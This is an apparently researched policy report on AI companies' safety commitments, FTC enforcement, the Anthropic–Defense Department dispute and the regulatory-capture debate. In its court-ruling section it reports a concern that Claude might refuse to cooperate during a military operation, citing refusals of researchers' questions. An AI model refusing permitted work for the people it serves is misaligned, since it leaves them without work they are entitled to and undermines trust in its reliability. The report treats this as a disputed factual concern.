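The task force did not necessarily cause all the measures that have dates attached. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators almost three months earlier, so for them the deadline may do little more than speed up the hiring. It could matter more at Meta, Nvidia and xAI. But xAI published only a placeholder framework for the Seoul deadline, and companies may do similarly little to meet this one. An announcement that a company has hired an auditor will be meaningful only if the company also discloses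 what the auditor can see and whom the auditor can tell.

### How a broken promise could become illegal

The Accord has no penalty of its own, but the FTC might be able to punish a company that misleads people about its compliance. The agency can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and likely to affect their decisions.

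The FTC has applied this idea to claims about digital security. In 2020 it accused Zoom of falsely telling users that their calls had end-to-end encryption, which would keep even Zoom from listening in. No law required Zoom to offer that protection, but the company settled and had to run a security programme with regular outside assessments. A company can therefore create a legal risk by describing a safeguard, even one it was free not to provide.

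Suppose a company that signed the Accord tells business customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor checks its controls, but it never hired one. The FTC would have a strong case because the statement is false and a buyer might rely on it. The case would be weaker if the company had hired an auditor and later openly ended the contract, because changing plans doesn't make the original promise a lie. To prove that the company never meant to keep its promise, the FTC would need evidence of what executives intended when they made it.

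A company that misses a date it only "aimed" to meet can say that it tried. It might also argue that it made its promise to the White House and that no customer relied on it. The FTC could reply that the signatories wrote in the Accord that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". A company that repeats its promises in advertising or a sales contract would find it even harder to deny that it meant them to influence buyers.

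The FTC's current investigation covers some of these issues. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. It asked for marketing materials as well as documents on the incidents, and The News International describes misleading claims about safety as one focus. The documents could show that a company's advertising contradicted what its staff knew. The demands came too late to explain the summer's pauses, but they give both companies a reason not to drop their new safeguards quietly.

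The FTC could also call a practice unfair, even if the company made no promise about it. It would have to show that the practice caused consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh it. This standard fits the break-ins better in one way, since the victims hadn't chosen to take part in a test. But the FTC's past cases over weak security mostly concerned companies that failed to protect their customers' data, and a court might not extend that reasoning to an attack on another business.

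Even a successful case might not cost the company much at first, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It more often obtains an order that lasts for many years, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. For an AI company, an order that made its safety promises enforceable could matter more than an initial fine.

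It is uncertain whether the FTC would bring such a case. Ferguson also sits on the White House task force, according to Engadget, so he would be judging companies' compliance with an agreement that his administration has praised. State attorneys general don't have that conflict. The eight states that sued OpenAI relied on consumer-protection laws, and states could use similar laws against a company that falsely claimed to be following the Accord.

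## Political pressure to loosen safety measures

The Accord was a partial change of direction for the Trump administration. From January 2025, when the president revoked Biden's executive order on AI, until the summer of 2026, federal officials mostly tried to reduce the rules on AI developers, and in one case punished a company for keeping limits on how the military could use its model. If companies took safety measures only because politicians wanted them, many of those measures should have weakened over that year and a half.

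### The effort to stop state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, while much of the technology industry wanted one national standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. The order couldn't cancel a state law, because it directs federal agencies and doesn't bind the states. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, raised this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President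 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, which is difficult when Congress has passed no general law on AI.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A draft House bill in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and similar laws. But the outline released in November would let stronger state laws stand, and Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so broad preemption now looks much less likely.

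Federal officials had more success with individual states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill on frontier AI. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which California already requires of mostly the same companies. The letter therefore probably prevented few new safety measures, apart from a child-protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue.

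Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but the state had already postponed the old law once, and businesses had opposed it from the start.

SB 53 was still in force in December 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance framework for the law within three weeks of the president's order, so the company evidently didn't wait to see whether the law would survive.

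### The order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that give truthful answers to factual questions and that developers haven't deliberately built to favour an ideology. The order applies only to government purchases. Companies can meet part of it by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model and the results of their own tests.

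OpenAI published a measurement of political bias in ChatGPT that October, and Anthropic published one for Claude in November. The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but both companies sell to people of every political view, so they had a commercial reason to show that their models were even-handed. The order may only have affected when they published.

The order is also only a partial example of pressure to loosen safety measures, because making a model even-handed doesn't make it more dangerous. The main risk is to anti-discrimination work, which the 2023 White House commitments had encouraged. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, so a company that wanted federal contracts could have decided to do less of this work or say less about it.

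### What the Defense Department and Anthropic each wanted

The clearest case of pressure to loosen a safety measure is the dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

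The department began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic offered the military looser terms than it offered commercial customers, allowing it, for example, to use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and had no technical way to block it.

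In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's AI contracts.

The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argues that the military faces uncertainty in its operations if the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. The concern is reasonable because a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do.

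Anthropic's answer was partly technical and partly moral. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set limits until the law catches up.

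On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

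### The ban and the court rulings

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on 4 March one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

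Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It won the California case and lost the Washington case by two votes to one.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for hostile intent | Yes | No, according to the majority |
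| Government's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Department's procedural errors | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against this designation and the wider bans | Department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked hostile intent, but the majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use.

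Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found the same evidence weak. The researchers had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Her account makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage, especially since they kept negotiating after the designation. But the appeals court needed to find only a reasonable concern about reliability, not a fear of sabotage.

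The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

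### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that allows "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless said the deal preserved limits on mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

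The contract's limits on autonomous weapons are weaker than that description suggests. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or the department's policy already requires human control. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to prohibit some legal uses. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. OpenAI also relied on technical limits, running its models only in the cloud, where it controls the safeguards and staff with security clearance can monitor the work.

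The department soon accepted something close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. An amendment of 2 March bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data that the government buys, a legal practice Amodei had objected to. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for accidental collection.

These terms make the government's case against Anthropic harder to accept. OpenAI kept technical control that Anthropic never had, but the department treated Anthropic's control over its model as the danger. The department may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the principle that the military may do anything lawful. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

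### A customer with the powers of a government

An ordinary customer that disliked Anthropic's terms could have chosen another supplier. Hegseth said he had many to choose from, and Amodei offered to help with the switch. Judge Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of its revenue.

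The government's other threats put much more at stake. No private buyer can force a supplier to serve it, order every federal agency to drop that supplier, or forbid thousands of other businesses to deal with it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So although the dispute began as a commercial negotiation, most of the pressure was political by the end of February.

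The boundary is less clear for defence contractors. If a contractor uses Claude to build something for the military, Anthropic's terms can affect what the military receives, and a careful buyer would want to know about that. Excluding Claude from such work is close to an ordinary purchasing decision, but banning a contractor from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business is not.

### Which measures weakened

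The table compares measures that existed or appeared after January 2025 with the pressures that could explain what happened to them.

| Measure | What happened | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Kept | Conviction, staff and reputation |
| Anthropic's other restrictions on military use | Mostly conceded in negotiations | The Defense Department as customer and authority |
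| Promises to pause or hold back a dangerous model | Weakened at several companies | Competition, and perhaps a weaker federal threat |
| Safety frameworks | Kept, and published by more companies | The Seoul deadline, then EU and state law |
| Testing by the US government | Kept, and extended to more companies | Continued federal interest |
| Protections for teenagers | Strengthened | Lawsuits, state law and pressure from Congress |
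| Text watermarks | Introduced | EU law |

On this record, safety measures do not simply follow the wishes of the US government. Companies did weaken their promises to pause, but competition explains the wording of the new policies better than government pressure does. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, but this is probably a coincidence, since the ultimatum concerned military uses and a policy of that length takes time to write.

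Most of the surviving measures are weaker evidence against a broader political explanation, because companies always had to consider politicians outside the federal government too. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and SB 53 became law the next month. The administration also kept its testing body, and the president exempted child-safety laws from his campaign against state rules. A company could therefore have kept almost all of its safety work for political reasons even while federal officials were asking for less regulation.

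Regulation is an unlikely reason for Anthropic's two military limits, because SB 53 doesn't require them and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military uses. Liability is also an unlikely reason, because people harmed by a military operation would find it very hard to sue the software supplier. The company kept the limits despite a specific threat. By its own estimate, keeping them has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

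Conviction is the most natural explanation for Anthropic's refusal to abandon these limits, and the refusal is better evidence of conviction than anything in the company's prospectus. Staff may have mattered too. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which suggests that many researchers care about these limits. A company that abandoned them could find it harder to hire and keep such people.

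The evidence has limits. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and could not have enforced the two it kept. Its founders may also have expected a public refusal to strengthen the company's reputation among businesses and recruits. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so the stand may turn out to have cost much less than seemed likely in February.

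## The argument that safety work is a way to obtain favourable rules

Critics argue that much of what AI companies say and do about safety is a tactic for getting rules that suit them. Investors and researchers made this accusation in 2023, and senior Trump administration officials have made it since 2025. Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude without limits is hard to explain as a commercial tactic, because the company lost business over it.

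The accusation can be true even if nobody is lying. A leading developer knows more about its models than any official does, and officials who want to write rules need its help. The worst dangers it describes haven't happened yet, so outsiders can't easily check whether it exaggerates them. The remedies it proposes, such as testing and published frameworks, are mostly measures it already takes and can easily afford. Its executives can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still come to emphasise the dangers whose remedies cost their company much less than they cost everyone else.

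Critics often run three separate claims together:

- Burdening rivals. Companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will impose rules that smaller competitors and open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, can't afford to follow.
- Gaining influence. Companies do visible safety work so that officials will treat them as responsible experts and let them help write the rules.
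- Avoiding stricter law. Companies display their own safety measures so that governments will see less need to regulate. This is forestalling, described by someone who disapproves of it.

A company that wants to burden its rivals wants more regulation, while one that wants to avoid stricter law wants less, so evidence of one motive can count against the other. For example, if a company campaigns for a binding law, it probably didn't adopt its voluntary measures to prevent one. Both motives can still be present if a company supports a mild law to prevent a severe one, or if different companies want different things. But a critic who treats both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of bad faith is making an unfalsifiable claim.

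### The economic theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, which companies can't lawfully do themselves. Each company in a small industry gains a lot from such a rule, while each consumer loses only a little, so the companies lobby harder. One of Stigler's examples was that American states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railways had more to lose from them.

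Economists call this regulatory capture, which means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that most people who use the term about AI are thinking of barriers to new competitors, as Stigler described. Researchers now also use it when companies successfully lobby for weak rules or none. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, regulators know much less than companies do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

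Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how selfish and sincere supporters of a rule can help each other. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups never had to cooperate. Critics of AI companies compare people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists and the companies to the bootleggers, although a founder who believes the warnings and owns shares could be both.

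Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then sell less or charge more, which raises the market price. The company comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. This is called "raising rivals' costs".

### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

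Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and reports, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if the law exempts developers with $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 4% | 0% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the law would barely affect the largest company but could close the start-up. The largest company could also recover the cost of complying quite easily. If it keeps 20% of any extra sales as profit, it needs $100 million of new business a year, which equals the combined annual sales of two such start-ups.

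An exemption spares the start-up this cost, but a company with revenue just above $500 million would still pay almost 4%. A threshold can therefore protect newcomers and still hurt the mid-sized companies that are closest to challenging the leaders.

The example makes the burden look heavier than it would often be. A small developer with one model has less to test and report than a company with a dozen. The largest company's main competitors are other very large companies, and the law gives it no advantage over them. For a start-up that wants to reach the frontier, the cost of training is the bigger obstacle, because $20 million is 2% of a billion-dollar training run.

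Some rules burden a competitor regardless of its revenue. For instance, an open-source developer can't monitor how people use a model after they download it, so requiring developers to monitor all use would effectively ban its product. This is why open-source developers have been so prominent in the argument about regulatory capture.

### Andreessen and Ng in 2023

Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's terms to AI in an essay published on 6 June 2023. He described fear of AI as a moral panic, with sincere "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who take advantage of them (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. The worry had some basis, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that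 a new agency should license the most capable models.

Point Nine, another investor, replied in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen speculated about his opponents' motives and said very little about whether AI is dangerous. The objection carries some weight because Point Nine backs start-ups and so had no obvious interest in rules that burden them.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar accusation in October 2023. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up*, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. Ng also thought the danger was vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*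 (2023). Whether that scientific judgement is correct does not depend on the companies' motives.

Ng's account fits some companies better than others. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so it had nothing to gain from public fear of open source. Altman had signed a public statement about extinction risk in May 2023, but so had Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, neither of whom ran an AI company. Their warnings did not start as a commercial invention, though a company might still exploit them, as the bootleggers exploited the Baptists.

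### David Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic, which argued that many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

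Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. In eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025), he asked whether Sacks had published any proposal for the federal regulation Sacks said was needed.

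SB 53 is a poor example of a law that burdens start-ups, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic. Sacks also attributed too much of the states' activity to Anthropic. Colorado had passed its AI Act in 2024, and three months before his post, 99 senators had voted against stopping state AI laws.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 could still be self-interested. Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law required fewer changes from it than from a large competitor that did neither. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". If SB 53 gave large developers a valuable advantage over smaller ones, more large developers would presumably have campaigned for it.

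Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when he was no longer AI czar. Another investor, Gavin Baker, had also criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or covered only the most advanced models. He thought AI would concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing power to train and run.

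This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but thresholds create a safety problem. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* notes that a threshold based on training cost could overlook risks from cheaper but capable models. Critics will accuse a company of burdening small developers if its proposed rule covers them, but exempting them may leave dangerous models unregulated.

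Sacks responded to Amodei's post with a different argument, one that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He compared an AI regulator to the government offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while the United States fell behind China. A size exemption wouldn't fully answer this argument, since many start-ups build on the largest companies' models and would have to wait for those models to be approved.

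Kahn sided with Amodei and compared AI to the restaurant business. Restaurants must follow food-safety rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them. He accepted that large chains probably find compliance easier. Restaurants are an example of safety rules and competition coexisting, but they are cheap to open, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about an industry with a few leading companies and enormous costs of entry.

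### Ferguson and the antitrust waiver

The accusation became more plausible in September 2026, when Amodei asked the government to let AI companies coordinate a slower pace of development. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

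His reasoning follows Stigler closely. New rules could keep competitors out, and an exemption could let the companies already in the market stop competing with each other. Together they could give those companies the benefits of a cartel with government approval. This is a more serious concern than the cost of reporting, and revenue thresholds in a safety law would not address it.

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. By October the request had apparently grown, or opponents were describing it less favourably. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, wrote that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

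Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the agreement to slow down would bind every company, because that would preserve the leaders' advantage. It is much less reasonable if only the leaders would have to slow down, since this would help smaller companies catch up, the opposite of what members of a cartel want.

Other developers did not support the waiver either. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. Yet OpenAI would gain as much from a cartel as Anthropic would. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law already allows some coordination to prevent catastrophes, so the request looks unnecessary but not necessarily sinister.

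Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, called the proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation. He argued that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere also has an interest in the rules, since it competes with those companies. Its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI graded, so strict rules would probably require more new work from it.

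Ferguson would probably have been wary of new AI rules no matter who proposed them. In a speech that the FTC (2025) published, he cited Stigler and argued for punishing harmful conduct after it happens instead of regulating in advance. In August 2026 he said that competition among model developers already looked healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about chips, energy and construction. By his account, then, safety rules and warnings hadn't yet given the leading developers a protected market.

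### Helping to write the rules, or keeping them away

The claim that companies use safety work to gain influence came up again after the White House Accord. The opinion newsletter AI Central argued that the signatories had written future law, because the Accord says its measures might become law. If lawmakers copied the Accord, the signatories could show that they already complied, while mid-sized and open-source developers would have to start paying for auditors and committees.

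The mechanism is plausible, but the newsletter also complained that the Accord was weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded that month. Companies that wanted to lock out competitors would have had a reason to make it strict and push for it to be binding. A weak, voluntary text is more consistent with an attempt to avoid stricter law.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), an academic version of the argument about avoiding law, examines privacy tools, bias-reduction methods, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". Federated learning, for example, trains a model without collecting data in one place. A company could use it both to protect people's privacy and to argue that the company should face weaker privacy requirements. A safety framework could also serve both purposes, since a company can point to it when legislators propose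 an audit.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* combines the claims about influence and avoidance. It argues that the US government had been regulating in line with industry expertise, for instance through the testing agreements of 2024, but that large parts of the industry fought hard against SB 1047. Companies may have preferred a process they could steer to binding duties. They may also have had honest objections to the bill, so their opposition to one law doesn't show whether they do safety work to obtain favourable rules.

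### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues' study of how companies influence AI policy is useful because it did not start from the assumption that companies want strict rules. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed each of them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

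| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | They lobby officials, including at private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Their money and computing power affect what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | They withhold facts or publish only flattering ones |
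| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' expertise and prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | They influence coverage, for example through sponsored content |

Several interviewees described safety work as a way for companies to influence regulation. One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another think-tank leader said that companies share selected examples of responsible behaviour partly to show that regulation is less necessary. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since they would spend little more and their competitors would have to catch up.

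Most interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it applied. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training runs cost billions of dollars. The other said developers weren't yet seeking them because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason is out of date, given that Anthropic alone brought in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026.

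Most interviewees also didn't think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Under the study's definition, a policy is captured only if industry influenced it and it harms the public interest, so a law doesn't qualify just because a company liked it or helped to draft it. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture come from companies and investors whose interests they serve, citing Andreessen's writings as one example.

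The study's sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Interviewees can report what companies try to do, but a count of 15 out of 17 doesn't measure how often agenda-setting works. The researchers left out cases in which industry influence benefits the public. The interviews predate the final passage of the EU AI Act and all state laws on frontier models.

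Later work also suggests that companies want less regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found that the most common justifications included complaints about red tape and claims that regulation stifles innovation. Their definition of capture is broad enough to include disputes over copyright and labour law, so the total is weak evidence about safety work in particular. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, although the opposite claim would have helped its case against a central AI regulator.

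For the industry in general, there is therefore better evidence that companies want to avoid stricter law than that they want to burden rivals. The main reasons to consider Anthropic separately are its support for SB 53 and Amodei's request for a waiver.

### What a selfish motive would and would not prove

A company can profit from a warning that is true. The Baptists' case against alcohol was no weaker because bootleggers also supported restricting its sale, and a filter that stops someone from getting help with a pathogen works equally well if the company installed it to please legislators. To show that a warning is false, a critic has to address the danger itself.

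There is also evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had little reason to make his former colleagues look more honest than they are, though he could be wrong about the danger.

Motives still matter when outsiders can't check a claim. If a company would gain from a rule, legislators have good reason to ask other experts whether the rule is necessary and whether a cheaper one would work. The accusers' interests matter in the same way. Developers with weaker safety programmes and venture capitalists with stakes in start-ups would gain from looser rules, but that doesn't make them wrong about regulatory capture.

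### Four predictions

The accusation is easier to assess if it predicts behaviour that sincere concern about safety would not. Four predictions are specific enough to test:

1. Safety spending favours what people outside the company can see. This follows from the claims about gaining influence and avoiding law. Companies should spend freely on published reports, partnerships and conferences, and much less on unseen work such as securing model weights or repeating a test that gave a reassuring result. Customers also reward visible work, however, so this pattern alone wouldn't prove a political motive.
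2. Large companies back rules without size thresholds. This follows from the claim about burdening rivals, because an exemption removes most of the burden. Support for a threshold that spares start-ups but catches mid-sized competitors would be partial evidence. A company that sincerely believes small developers can build dangerous models might oppose exemptions too, but it should then also support help with their costs.
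3. Large companies resist rules that bind only themselves. A company that wants to burden rivals gains nothing from such a rule, and one that wants to avoid stricter law would rather have no rule at all. Support for a rule that is costly to the leaders alone would therefore be strong evidence against both claims. Opposition would be weaker evidence for them, since a company might fear losing to careless competitors that the rule doesn't cover.
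4. Safety effort falls when regulation becomes unlikely. This follows most directly from the claim about avoiding law, as in the forestalling model. Warnings should become rarer too if their purpose was to invite rules, because they would no longer serve it. This prediction is hard to test, because another government's rules often replace the pressure that has gone.

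## What lobbying, election money and safety budgets show about the charge

Companies that try to influence a law leave records such as letters to legislators, lobbying reports and disclosures of political donations. These records and the little that outsiders know about safety budgets allow a rough check of the charge and the four predictions that follow from it.

### Positions on the main laws

The table covers five large developers and gives the form of each position in brackets. The form matters because a letter about a bill that legislators can still change may affect the outcome, while a company risks almost nothing by praising a law that has already passed.

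| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | California bills of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sought lighter duties (private paper to officials), later signed the Code of Practice | Opposed (letter) | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead (letter), said after passage that it could live with the law | Supported after signing (statement) | Supported four (statement) |
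| Anthropic | Signed the Code | Asked for changes, then cautiously approved (two letters) | Supported before passage (statement) | Raised concerns before signing, supported afterwards (statements) | Unclear |
| Google | Sought lighter duties for model developers (lobbying), later signed the Code | Raised concerns (letter) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Refused to sign the Code (statement) | Raised concerns (letter) | Welcomed after signing (statement) | Unclear | Unclear |
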